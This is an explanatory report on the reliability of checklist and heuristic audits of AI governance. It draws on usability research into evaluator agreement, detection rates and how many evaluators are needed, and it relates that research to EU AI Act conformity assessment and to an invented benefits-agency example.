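# How reliable are checklists and expert heuristics for auditing the governance of AI systems?

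## What is a checklist audit, and what would make it reliable?

In an audit, someone compares an organisation's conduct or products with existing standards. Company audits took their modern form after 1844, when the British Parliament began to require audited accounts from company directors. Safety audits developed in response to accidents in nineteenth-century factories. Auditors began examining artificial intelligence (AI) only recently. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, divides their work into technology-oriented audits, which test a system's outputs for different inputs, and process-oriented audits, which examine how the provider runs itself. A governance audit is process-oriented. The auditor examines the policies, roles, controls and records an organisation uses to manage an AI system, and may never run the system.

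Many AI governance audits are checklist audits, in which the auditor goes through a fixed list of criteria and records whether the system or the organisation meets each one. This is cheap, every organisation faces the same questions, and the audit leaves a written record. Its reliability depends on whether a second auditor with the same list would report the same problems, and whether the reported problems are the ones that exist. An audit can do well on only one of these.

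### Three things called a checklist

In surgery and aviation, a checklist reminds people to do things they already know how to do. Before the first incision, the surgical team confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and the site of the incision. Before take-off, pilots read through their settings. Everyone present can quickly see whether a step has been done. How well checklists work in hospitals has varied from study to study.

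Software designers use the word "heuristic" more loosely, to mean a general principle that helps an inspector look for problems. In a heuristic evaluation, a method from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, evaluators judge a design against a short list of these principles. One example is that users should always be able to tell what the system is doing. The heuristics only suggest what might count as a problem, and the evaluators have to do the searching themselves. *Sale Must End* (Cockton and Woolrych, 2002), a critique of low-cost usability methods, points out that such a list saves time by narrowing what evaluators have to think about. It does not lead them step by step through everything that might be wrong, so their choice of which features and tasks to examine is close to random.

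The remaining kind is a list of conformity criteria. Each item is a requirement, and the auditor decides whether the organisation meets it. The result is a verdict of pass, fail, or pass with corrections.

Filling in a list of audit criteria is often much closer to heuristic evaluation than to completing the surgeon's checklist, although the two lists look alike. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), which the European Data Protection Board commissioned without adopting its views, mixes items that can be checked directly with items that require judgment. One item is whether the code carries a digital signature over the entire package, which any competent person can settle in a few minutes. Another is whether the developers chose a model that is appropriate in its simplicity and intelligibility, considering efficiency, quality and accuracy. The auditor has to weigh these qualities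 against each other, and auditors weigh them differently. Usability research is relevant here because HCI researchers have measured since 1990 what happens when experts apply general criteria to a particular system, and few other fields have done so for as long. The comparison is still an analogy, because a confusing menu and an unfair decision are different kinds of fault.

### Where auditors and developers use such lists on AI

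*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of more than 75 organisations that had issued ethical guidelines for AI. Most of these guidelines converge on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The paper also reports a common complaint that people interpret such principles too rigidly or too loosely for them to guide practical work. Responsible-AI checklists are one response to this problem. A team works through a list of questions or actions on ethics and harm while it builds or deploys a system, usually voluntarily and without showing its answers to outsiders.

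The United Kingdom's National Audit Office (NAO) and the public audit offices of Brazil, Finland, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have produced a catalogue that turns the risks of government AI into checklists of what is expected at each stage of a system's life, from governance and data quality to monitoring once it is in use.

The common reference in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary document from the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST developed it over 18 months with input from more than 240 organisations, and it is now under revision. An auditor who keeps strictly to a list will stop looking for whatever its publisher removes, and the White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

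ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. An organisation can pay a certification body to audit it against the standard. The certificate covers the management system, not the behaviour of any particular model.

The European Union's AI Act makes assessment a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists examples such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and some systems that control access to public services. As of December 2026, the requirements for these systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the examples above, and to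 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The legislators attributed the delay partly to late technical standards, which meant that some of the criteria assessors are meant to apply were not ready.

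For most Annex III uses, the assessor will be the provider, the company or public body that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* leaves everything in Annex III except biometrics to "internal control", which doesn't involve a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has designated to carry out assessments). Under *Annex VI* of the Act, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the system complies, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after release are consistent with that documentation. Article 43 also allows the Commission to bring in outside assessors later and requires it to consider how well internal control protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so the reliability of a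 self-administered checklist has some legal weight.

### A failure that a careful auditor can pass

A value failure occurs when a system or its management violates something people hold important, such as fairness, privacy, autonomy or accountability. In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide which claims to refuse. Its policy promises a human review to anyone who asks, its website has a form for requests, and its organisation chart shows a review unit. But the agency never hired anyone for the unit, and nobody opens the mailbox where the requests arrive.

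Claimants in this case have no way to contest a decision about their income, and nobody is accountable for mistakes. Testing the model would not reveal these problems, because the model may be working as its developers intended.

Two careful auditors could disagree about whether an agency meets an item in Galdon Clavell's checklist, which is whether mechanisms are "implemented to enable data subjects to request human intervention" or to refute an automated result. The first auditor reads the policy, finds the form, submits a test request, receives an automatic acknowledgement and records a pass, because a person is able to request intervention. The second asks for the last fifty requests and the decisions on them, learns that there are no decisions, and records a failure, because a mechanism with no people in it is not a mechanism for human intervention. They differ over what "implemented"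 means and how much evidence is enough. Galdon Clavell tells auditors to look for evidence on every question, and elsewhere lists "redress metrics, if applicable" among the things to collect. Figures on completed reviews would expose the unstaffed unit, but "if applicable" lets the first auditor skip them.

Mökander quotes a definition of the safety audit in which the auditor compares what a business does with both what it says it does and what the law requires. The first auditor of the benefits agency compared the agency's promises with the criterion but did not check what the agency does. Providers who mostly check documents against other documents, as Annex VI allows, risk the same omission. Mökander also warns that a safety audit can become a box-ticking exercise that gives a false sense of security. A tick beside an appeal route that does not work would be an example.

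More evidence would settle the dispute about the review unit, because whether anyone reads the requests is a matter of fact. Disputes about fairness can be harder to settle. Mökander, Morley and colleagues note that several accepted definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, including demographic parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups) and equality of opportunity (equal rates among the people who qualify). Two auditors who use different definitions can study the same figures, make no errors and reach opposite answers, and there is no correct answer until someone chooses a definition.

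### Measuring agreement and correctness

If the second auditor had also stopped at the form, the two would have agreed completely, and the claimants would still have had no appeal. This could well happen, because auditors who trained together and read the same documents are likely to overlook the same things. Disagreement is more informative. If one auditor reports a problem and the other does not, one of them has either missed a real problem or raised a false alarm, but we cannot tell which auditor is wrong just by comparing their reports.

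HCI researchers measure agreement by counting problems. For two evaluators:

any-two agreement = problems both report / distinct problems either reports

With more than two evaluators, the researcher averages the any-two agreement across every possible pair. The calculation leaves out items that both evaluators passed, which matters a good deal for checklists because evaluators can agree on many of those items by chance. If two auditors each mark 10 items out of 100 as failures at random, they will give the same answer on 82 items on average. But of the 19 or so items that either one failed, they will share about one, so their any-two agreement will be near 5%.

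Correctness needs a third thing to compare with, a set of problems known to be real. Cockton and Woolrych, following earlier work by Sears, call a reported problem that is in the real set a hit, a real problem that nobody reported a miss, and a reported problem that is not real a false alarm. Three measures follow:

thoroughness = hits / (hits + misses)

validity = hits / (hits + false alarms)

effectiveness = thoroughness × validity

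Suppose auditor A reports 12 problems in the benefits system and auditor B reports 10, with 4 in common. Together they report 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 distinct problems, so their agreement is 4/18, or 22%. Low figures like this are common among usability experts. Later investigation shows that 3 of the 18 were false alarms, leaving 15 hits. Complaints and court cases reveal 10 real problems that neither auditor reported. The pair's thoroughness is therefore 15/25, or 60%, their validity is 15/18, or 83%, and their effectiveness is 50%. Either auditor alone would have been less thorough. If all three false alarms were A's, then A found 9 of the 25 real problems and B found 10, so an agency that hired only one of them would have learned of at most 40%.

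Two other invented pairs, auditing the same system with its 25 real problems, show how far agreement and correctness can drift apart.

| What the two auditors report | Any-two agreement | Thoroughness | Validity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 problems, 4 shared, 3 false | 22% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| The same 10 problems, 5 false | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 9 problems each, none shared, none false | 0% | 72% | 100% | 72% |

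A manager who saw only the agreement column would hire the pair in the middle row.

The set of real problems is hard to establish in practice. Usability researchers usually do it by watching people use the system and noting where they get stuck, but AI auditing has no such standard procedure. Complaints, lawsuits and incident reports reveal some of what auditors missed, often years later. Alternatively, an experimenter can plant faults in a system and count how many the auditors find. If the set is incomplete, real problems that nobody discovers make thoroughness look better than it is, and real problems that an auditor reported but nobody confirmed count as false alarms, which makes validity look worse than it is.

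Effectiveness also weights every problem equally, and counts misses and false alarms the same. Cockton and Woolrych say the consequences depend on the setting. In some projects any hit is a gain, whatever the evaluators missed, while for an online shop a miss can be fatal. In the benefits agency, a false alarm about the review unit takes someone an afternoon to check, but a miss leaves people without an income and with nobody to tell.

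## How often do two experts find the same problems?

The evaluator effect is the finding that evaluators who inspect the same thing by the same method report substantially different problems. It appears even in usability tests, the usual standard for judging other methods, in which evaluators watch people use a product and often ask them to think aloud. Evaluators who watch the same users still report different problems, although we would expect their lists to match if the users were the ones revealing the problems.

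### Four evaluators and the same recordings

*The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) reports a study in which four evaluators independently analysed the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. All four evaluators reported only 20% of these, while 46% were reported by just one. *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006), a dissertation that collects the early measurements, gives the any-two agreement, the average overlap between two evaluators' lists, as 42%. Two of the four evaluators were beginners, so the study did not compare only experts.

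Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from all 93, including ones they had missed. No problem appeared on all four lists. Eleven appeared on more than one, but for 4 of those 11, only one or two of the four evaluators had noticed the problem when they watched the recordings.

Evaluators miss severe problems less often, but they still miss many. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a shorter account of the experiment by the same researchers, reports that all four evaluators found the same 41% of the severe problems, while 22% were found by only one evaluator.

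Four people is a small sample, but later experiments have produced similar numbers. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had four researchers watch 16 recordings of people looking for a nonstop flight on an airline's website. Of the 38 problems on the final list, 47% were found by only one researcher and 18% by all four. Their any-two agreement was 41%, ranging from 25% to 48% across pairs.

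Capra's own experiment was much larger, with 21 practitioners (median experience ten years) and 23 graduate students. They all watched the same eleven-minute recording of four people using a film database to find the films that two actors had made together. The final list had 41 problems, and the average evaluator reported 22% of them, about nine. The most obvious problem, reported by 41 of the 44 evaluators, was that the search box required for the task was at the very bottom of a long page. One user spent minutes failing to find it. Nine problems were each reported by only one evaluator. Any-two agreement was 37% among both practitioners and students, so experience did not make evaluators agree more overall, although practitioners agreed slightly more on the severe problems (50% against 45%).

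### Other methods, and teams that work in their own way

Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003) and found that agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The studies covered heuristic evaluation, thinking-aloud tests and the cognitive walkthrough, a stricter procedure in which the evaluator goes through a task and asks at each action whether a user would know what to do. None of the three methods was consistently better than the others. Differences between evaluators appeared among both novices and experienced evaluators, for both cosmetic and severe problems, and in both simple and complex systems.

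Jacobsen and John (1999), in *A Tale of Two Critics*, studied two analysts who used the walkthrough on the same system. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* puts their agreement at 6%. This result matters most to anyone who hopes that a more detailed procedure will make auditors agree.

Heuristic evaluation is the method closest to a checklist audit. In the large studies of it in Capra's tables, agreement between two evaluators ranges from 7% to 45%. The 7% comes from 43 first-year computer science students and the 45% from 77 readers of a computing newspaper. Agreement was 33% among 19 usability specialists who evaluated a telephone banking system. The groups inspected different systems, so these figures don't show which group was more skilled.

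Professional teams using their usual methods agree even less. In 1998 the usability consultant Rolf Molich began a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE), in which teams independently evaluate the same product. In the first, four teams evaluated a desktop calendar and reported 162 problems, only one of which was found by all four. Two of the teams reported 100 problems between them and had 2 in common. Sauro calculates an average agreement of about 4%.

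In CUE-2, nine teams tested the same website. They differed markedly in the tasks they gave their users and in how they reported the results (Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues, 2011, *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*). They spent between 16 and 218 person-hours on the work. Any-two agreement among the six teams that relied entirely on user testing was 7%, and the average team found 22% of the problems that the six found together. Students wrote two of the CUE-2 reports, and Capra describes a later conference tutorial where many of the usability professionals who tried to pick out those two could not.

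CUE teams chose their own tasks, methods and test users, so they disagreed partly because they had watched different people do different things. Evaluators who watch the same recordings have fewer reasons to disagree. Sauro collected 33 agreement figures from the literature and found a median of 27% overall, but 59% in studies where every evaluator had watched the same people. The 59% comes partly from very small experiments, three of which had only two evaluators each. When Sauro and colleagues later added two results of about 30%, they reported an average of 48%. The drop is hard to interpret because the earlier figure was a median and the later one is a mean. The median of the resulting eleven values is 42%.

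Many AI auditors are in the same position as the CUE teams. They choose which documents to request, whom to interview and what to test, so two auditors may never look at the same evidence. If the usability results carry over, giving both auditors the same file would raise their agreement considerably, but probably only to about 40%.

### Why the lists differ

Hertzum and Jacobsen put the effect down to vagueness about goals, procedures and criteria. They think that no method can remove it completely.

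Before looking for obstacles, an evaluator has to decide what people are trying to do with the product. If the method doesn't specify this, evaluators choose different tasks and so examine different parts of the system. Even a fixed task can be ambiguous. Participants in the airline experiment had to find a nonstop flight, but the instructions did not specify a class of seat. One participant looked for the cheapest first-class seat, and the evaluators had to decide whether this was a usability problem or a reasonable reading of the task. In the benefits agency from the previous section, an auditor who follows a refused claim from the claimant's side will soon ask where appeals go, while one who follows a caseworker entering a new claim might finish without opening the appeals page.

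A vague procedure leads to anchoring, in which people start from whatever comes to mind first and do not move far enough from it. In a heuristic evaluation, one evaluator may scan each screen while another searches for particular faults, pursues a user's goal or follows a task step by step, depending on their own experience. Capra compares this to medical diagnosis, where doctors form a few hypotheses from early evidence and use them to decide what to examine next. Two doctors who start with different hypotheses will order different tests. Evaluators also commonly anchor on their own reactions. In the airline experiment, one evaluator reported that it was unclear why the site labelled certain flights as recommended, but this was the evaluator's own confusion, as none of the participants had mentioned it.

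In a 1991 experiment cited by Woolrych and colleagues, Jeffries, Miller, Wharton and Uyeda asked evaluators to record how they found each problem. Evaluators working from a set of guidelines said that they noticed 23% of their problems while applying a guideline about something else, and that 34% came from their earlier experience with the system. So more than half of the problems they reported did not come from using the guidelines as intended. I expect the same of an experienced AI auditor with a checklist. This is not bad in itself, since the extra problems may be real, but auditors differ in experience, so two of them using the same checklist may report different problems.

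Vague criteria let almost anything count as a problem. In the airline experiment, one evaluator objected that an offer of travel insurance appeared where the flight details should have been. Sauro and colleagues suspected that the airline had done this deliberately, because insurance is profitable. Whether it is a defect depends on whether the evaluator sides with the customer or the company. AI auditors face the same choice when an agency slows appeals to save money.

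Tighter criteria for what counts as a problem raise agreement somewhat. Sauro and colleagues gave their evaluators no definition of a problem, and afterwards they deleted 23 of the 61 distinct items as observations or suggestions. This raised agreement from about 36% to 41%. A definition given at the start might have had a different effect, because it could have changed what the evaluators looked for. A written definition can also be loose. Hvannberg and Law, in *Novice Evaluators’ Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively*, gave their evaluators six criteria for recognising a problem. One was that the user cannot continue without outside help, which is easy to see on a recording. Another was that the user made a negative comment about part of the interface, which would include nearly any complaint.

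### Critical to one evaluator, minor to another

The 1998 experiment mixed beginners with experienced evaluators, but *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) used 19 evaluators who were all experienced professionals. Nine analysed recordings of moderated test sessions, and ten analysed recordings of unmoderated ones. Each group watched five users. On average, a professional in the first group reported 33% of all the problems their group found, and a professional in the second reported 32%. For problems that at least one person rated critical or serious, the figures were 50% and 40%.

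Part of the gap between a third and the 52% that the average evaluator found in 1998 comes from the number of evaluators. More evaluators find more problems together, so each person's share of the total is smaller. With two evaluators, the average share cannot fall below 50% even if their lists have nothing in common. Capra simulated smaller studies by drawing evaluators at random from the 44. In groups of four, the average person's share was 49%, close to the 1998 result, although the same people had found only 22% of the full list. Any-two agreement does not have this defect, so it is better for comparing studies of different sizes.

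The professionals also disagreed about how much the problems mattered. Of the problems that several people in the moderated group reported, 24% were rated critical by one person and minor by another. In the unmoderated group, the figure was 30%. Critical and minor are opposite ends of the scale, so a team with time to fix only the critical problems would fix different ones depending on whose report it read.

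Capra's evaluators also disagreed about how severe the problems were. Thirty-eight reported a problem with the checkboxes on a results page, and half rated it minor while half rated it serious or critical. Of the twelve problems that at least ten evaluators reported, nine had a split between minor and severe ratings that was not significantly different from even. The practitioners' any-two agreement on which problems were severe was 57%, higher than the 20% to 28% that Hertzum and Jacobsen had found for severity ratings in earlier studies. But Capra's evaluators rated only the problems they had found themselves, and Capra thinks agreement might have been lower if everyone had rated every problem.

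Experts also disagree when they act as judges. Capra asked three judges to decide which of the 41 problems were real, meaning serious or critical. All three agreed on only 17, and a majority vote settled the other 24. A different panel could therefore have changed the thoroughness and validity scores of all 44 evaluators.

Discussing problems with colleagues can change how severely evaluators rate them, though not always in the same direction. According to Hvannberg and Law, when the professionals in the 2014 study met in groups of four or five to merge the more serious items on their lists, they discarded 17% and downgraded another 34% to minor. In an earlier experiment by Law and Hvannberg, though, novices tended to raise their severity ratings when they worked in pairs. When Law and Hvannberg repeated this with eight novices, the severity ratings hardly changed, but the novices became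 more confident. An auditor's greater confidence after meeting with colleagues is therefore weak evidence that the rating is right.

### Who decides that two reports describe the same problem?

All the agreement figures above depend on someone judging which reports describe the same problem. Sometimes this is easy. In the airline experiment, one evaluator wrote that the filters reset after the user chose the first flight, and another wrote the same thing at greater length. But the researchers also matched two complaints about the insurance page, that it was cluttered and that the flight details should have been where the insurance offer was, because they treated both as signs of a confusing page. Someone else could reasonably have counted two problems, since a designer could fix either one and leave the other.

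Small decisions like this have large effects on the result. Suppose two evaluators report 10 problems each, and a strict matcher finds 4 in common. Their agreement is 4 of 16 distinct problems, or 25%. A more lenient matcher who accepts two more pairs gets 6 of 14, or 43%, from the same reports. According to Sauro, only one study in his review defined how the researchers decided that two reports described the same problem.

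In 2008 Hornbæk and Frøkjær made the most serious challenge to the evaluator effect, by studying how people decide whether two problems are the same. Fifty novices ran usability tests and compared the problems they had found, first individually and then in teams. Ten HCI experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, close to the figure in other studies, but the individuals, the teams and the experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same. In a companion experiment, *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008), the same researchers gave 52 novices identical sets of reports and one of four matching techniques. One technique was to match problems that had similar solutions, and another was to set priorities for the product's owner. The techniques produced different numbers of matches and matched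 different problems.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær conclude that researchers should stop assuming that a correct matching exists. They see matching as a way for evaluators to make sense of what they have found. If they are right, the evaluator effect has no exact size, and the difference between a study that reports 31% and one that reports 41% means little.

Yet the matching does not explain most of the disagreement. In their own data, overall agreement hardly depended on who matched the problems. By Sauro's figures, it was 41% when the experts did so individually and 47% when the novices did so in groups. Capra kept the matching constant by having three judges compare every report from the 44 evaluators with one master list, and agreement was still only 37%. How finely the researchers divide the problems does matter. Another team had used a slightly longer version of Capra's recording and counted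 11 problems instead of 41. Even with this shorter list, their evaluators found only about a third of the problems, which is not much better than the 22% found by Capra's evaluators.

Differences in wording don't explain all the disagreement between evaluators. In Capra's recording, the person running the test twice told the lost user to scroll down to the bottom of the page. Anyone listening could hear this, and it mattered because it meant the user had failed that part of the task, yet only 16 of the 44 evaluators mentioned it. Capra points out that some of the others may have thought it belonged in a different part of a full report, but no matching rule could count those 28 evaluators as agreeing with the 16. The severity lists from 1998 required no matching, because all four evaluators chose their ten worst problems from the same list of 93, and still no problem appeared on all four lists.

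Checklist audits match findings only coarsely, because two auditors count as agreeing whenever they fail the same item, even if their reasons differ. Suppose both auditors of the benefits agency fail the item on human intervention, one because nobody works in the review unit and the other because the request form exists only in a language that many claimants can't read. Their checklists would match on this item, although they found different problems. If the agency translated the form but left the unit empty, it would fix only one of those problems, and claimants would still be waiting for an answer.

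## How many evaluators are needed?

Two evaluators usually report different problems, so an organisation that hires both learns more than it would from either one. How much more it learns, and how many evaluators it needs, depend on how likely one evaluator is to find a given problem and whether evaluators tend to miss the same problems.

### Four experiments in 1990

In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, Nielsen and Molich (1990) asked people who were not usability experts to inspect small systems and report every usability problem they could find. The researchers then compared each report with a list of known problems.

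| System | Evaluators | Known problems | Average share one evaluator found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teledata, an on-screen information service (ten printed screens) | 37 computer science students | 52 | 51% |
| Mantel, an invented telephone directory service (a one-page description) | 77 readers of a Danish computing magazine | 30 | 38% |
| Savings, a telephone banking line (working system) | 34 computer science students | 48 | 26% |
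| Transport, a telephone line for bus information (working system) | the same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

Even on the easiest system, the average evaluator missed half the problems. Nielsen and Molich think the telephone lines were harder because a spoken message is gone before the evaluator can think about it. Evaluators who did well on one system did not reliably do well on another. The students' scores on one telephone line explained only a third of the variation in their scores on the other, although the two systems were similar.

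Pooling the reports of several evaluators helped a great deal. In all four experiments, poor evaluators sometimes found hard problems and good evaluators sometimes missed easy ones, so a weak evaluator could still add to a strong one's list. If evaluators had differed only in skill, the best one would have found everything the others did, and hiring more would not have helped.

Nielsen and Molich measured how much pooling helps by having a computer draw thousands of random groups of evaluators from each experiment and merge their lists. Groups of five found more than half of the problems even in Transport, and the researchers expected such groups to find about two thirds in general. The share of problems found rose steeply up to five evaluators and grew little after about ten. Nielsen and Molich recommended using three to five evaluators and spending any remaining money on other methods,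 such as watching users. They also thought evaluators should work alone until each has written a report, because people who start together may steer each other towards the same problems.

This advice is based on tests of small systems, one of which fitted on a single page. The evaluators were not specialists, and Nielsen and Molich believed specialists would do better. The researchers compiled the list of known problems and added to it whenever an evaluator reported one they had overlooked. They did not check the list by watching users, so the published shares of problems found may be too high. The pooled figures also depend on merging the reports without error, which is difficult when people disagree about which problems are the same.

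The condition about size matters most for audits. According to *Novice Heuristic Evaluations of a complex interface* (1999), the recommended numbers do not apply to complex interfaces, because evaluators concentrate on some sections and ignore others. An AI system, with its training data, contracts, policies and complaint records, is much more like a complex interface than a one-page directory service.

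### What each extra evaluator adds

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, described the flattening curve with a formula. Let λ (lambda) be the detection rate, the probability that one evaluator finds a given problem. The evaluator then misses it with probability 1 − λ. If i evaluators work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself i times, or (1 − λ)^i. The probability that at least one of them finds it is whatever remains, 1 − (1 − λ)^i. For a system with N problems, the expected number found is therefore:

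Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)^i)

The average λ in their data was 0.31. At that rate, five evaluators would find 84% of the problems (1 − 0.69^5), and ten would find 98%. With a λ of 0.10, five evaluators would find only 41%, and 16 would be needed to find more than 80%.

Both of these detection rates are realistic. Nielsen and Landauer fitted the formula to five user tests and six heuristic evaluations. λ ranged from 0.12 for an office software package to 0.58 for a banking system inspected by 14 people with expertise in both usability and that type of system. Five evaluators would find 47% of the problems at the lower rate and 99% at the higher. Someone planning an inspection without knowing λ therefore cannot tell whether five people will find nearly all the problems or fewer than half.

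Some of the variation has known causes. Problems are probably easier to find in a rough first design than in a polished one. Nielsen also found that evaluators were much more likely to notice a missing feature in a running prototype than in a paper mock-up. Governance auditors may therefore fail to notice that a system has no route of appeal, since they often look for one on paper.

Nielsen and Landauer also calculated how many evaluators are worth paying for. For a heuristic evaluation in a medium-large project, they assumed a fixed cost of $4,000, plus $600 per evaluator, and a benefit of $15,000 per problem found. With 41 problems and a λ of 0.31, the ratio of benefits to costs is highest at about four evaluators, but hiring more is still worthwhile as long as each one adds more than $600 in benefits. The sixteenth finds on average about a twentieth of a new problem, worth roughly $730.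 The seventeenth adds about $500, so the organisation should stop at 16. If λ were 0.10 and nothing else changed, it should hire 44.

The right number of evaluators also depends on how much harm a missed problem can do. *The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* calculates a manufacturer's expected loss from errors that testing misses, and recommends adding test users as long as each one reduces that loss by more than they cost. For an adrenaline autoinjector, which delivers an emergency dose, the first estimate of the best number was 100 users. This calculation covers the manufacturer's own losses. In the benefits agency whose review unit has no staff, claimants bear most of the loss, so the agency will hire too few auditors if it considers only its own budget.

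### Five users, or ten?

The formula became famous through Nielsen's (2000) web column about user tests, *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*. Nielsen took the average λ of 31%, rounded the result for five users to 85%, and called larger tests a waste of resources.

In the column, Nielsen thought that finding every problem would take at least 15 users. He recommended that a company with enough money for 15 users run three tests with five users each and improve the design after each one. By his arithmetic, the second test would find most of the 15% of original problems that the first had missed, leaving about 2%. It would also show whether the repairs had worked. The advice applied only to users who are alike and use the product in similar ways. For a website with two very different groups, such as children and parents, he recommended three or four users from each.

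Many researchers adopted the number five without these conditions. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, examined 50 works published between 2001 and 2009 that cited Nielsen and Landauer. Of these, 31 adopted the five-user rule, although many acknowledged its limitations, and 19 criticised it. Outside HCI, in fields such as healthcare and car engineering, nine out of eleven adopted it. The rule suits certification audits poorly because an auditor who inspects once and then issues a certificate has no later rounds to catch what the first one missed.

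Critics soon produced tests in which five users found far fewer than 85% of the usability problems. Borsci and colleagues describe one such test, a 2001 study by Spool and Schroeder in which 49 people tested four websites. In a 2007 study by Lindgaard and Chattratichart, five users found 35%.

A particular group of five users may do poorly even where groups of five do well on average. Faulkner, in *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Groups of five found anywhere from 55% to 99% of the problems. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A client hires only one group and can't know whether it is a good one, so the worst case matters as much as the average. Faulkner's results influenced the US Food and Drug Administration, whose 2011 draft guidance on testing medical devices recommended 15 users.

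Borsci and colleagues take a middle position. They accept five users when missed problems would have minor consequences, when each participant is known to find about 30% of the problems, or when a decision is urgent and safety is not at stake. Few audits of high-risk AI systems would meet the first or last condition, and nobody has established that AI auditors each find about 30% of the problems.

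A rival rule, published in 2010, put the number at 10±2. It came from a regression on 27 published experiments, which estimated that finding 80% of the problems takes nine users in a thinking-aloud test, eight evaluators in a heuristic evaluation, or eleven in a cognitive walkthrough. For heuristic evaluation, the number of evaluators explained only 37% of the variation in the results. Two or three evaluators found 68% of the problems in one experiment and 8% in another, so the rule is a poor guide to any particular inspection. It also relies on the original researchers' lists of problems, which are often incomplete.

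### Why the formula is too optimistic

Nielsen and Landauer's formula uses a single average detection rate, as if every problem were equally easy to see. The 1990 experiments had already shown that problems differ widely in how easy they are to see. In the directory service, 95% of the evaluators reported that the system erased the telephone number the user had typed. Only 12% of evaluators reported that the bus line arranged some of its information by the company's internal departments, when the public knew only the bus numbers.

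Suppose half the problems in a system have a detection rate of 0.5 and the other half have a rate of 0.05, for an average of 0.275. The table compares the formula's prediction from this average with what the evaluators would find.

| Evaluators | Predicted from the average | Easy half found | Hard half found | All problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 5% | 28% |
| 5 | 80% | 97% | 23% | 60% |
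| 10 | 96% | 99.9% | 40% | 70% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 100% | 64% | 82% |

The prediction is correct for one evaluator but too high for two or more. The first few evaluators find nearly all the easy problems, and later ones mostly find the same problems again. These repeats keep the average detection rate high but add no new problems to the list. In this example, the formula predicts that five evaluators will find 80% of the problems, but it takes 18.

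When some problems are harder to find than others, using the average detection rate always underestimates the share that several evaluators will all miss. The probability that five evaluators all miss a problem is 3% in the easy half and 77% in the hard half, which averages to 40%. For a problem with the average detection rate, the probability is only 20%. This follows from Jensen's inequality: when a curve bends upwards, as (1 − λ)^i does, the average of its values is higher than its value at the average.

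An AI system could easily have this mixture of problems. A policy without a date might be in the easy half, and a review unit with a working web form but no staff might be in the hard half. Ten auditors would almost certainly report the missing date, but there would be a 60% chance that none of them found the unstaffed unit.

In *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests*, Law and Hvannberg analysed sessions in which 17 users from four countries tried out a website for sharing teaching materials. The sessions revealed 88 problems, of which 41 came up with only one user and none came up with more than nine. The average detection rate was 0.14, and they concluded that it takes 11 users to find 80% of the problems. They estimated that five users would find only 68% of even the severe ones.

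The estimate of 11 is based on the assumption that the 88 problems are the complete list. So many problems were found only once that there are probably others nobody found, and leaving these out makes the estimated detection rate too high. In 2012 the usability researcher Martin Schmettow reanalysed the data, first with a standard correction for unseen problems and then with a model that also accounts for some problems being easier to find than others.

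| Assumptions | Problems still unseen after 17 users | Users needed to find 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All problems equally visible, no correction for unseen ones | 8 | 11 |
| All problems equally visible, corrected for unseen ones | 20 | 16 |
| Visibility varies, and the model estimates the unseen ones | 74 | 56 |

The first estimate, which seems to support the 10±2 rule, fits the data worst. It underestimates both the number of problems that only one user encounters and the number that many users encounter. The last model fits much better and implies that the 17 users found only about half of the problems. The 56 refers to test users, not expert evaluators, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

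The estimate of 56 has a 90% interval of 37 to 165, which is too wide for planning a budget. The estimate also depends on how the researchers matched the problems. If they mistake two descriptions of one problem for two separate problems, they may count extra problems that only one user seems to have encountered, which inflates the model's estimate of how many remain unseen.

Schmettow concluded that no fixed number can be right for every study. *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?* instead recommends "late control", in which researchers set a target in advance, such as finding 80% of the problems, and keep adding users until the estimated share found reaches it. Auditors could do the same if they had a trustworthy estimate of how many problems remained undiscovered.

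### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists have a similar difficulty when they want to know how many deer live in a forest. They catch some, mark them and let them go, and later catch a second group. If many of the second group carry marks, the first catch must have included a large part of the population. This method is called capture-recapture. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, explain how to apply it to software inspections, where each inspector's report is a catch and a defect that two inspectors report is a recapture. For two inspectors:

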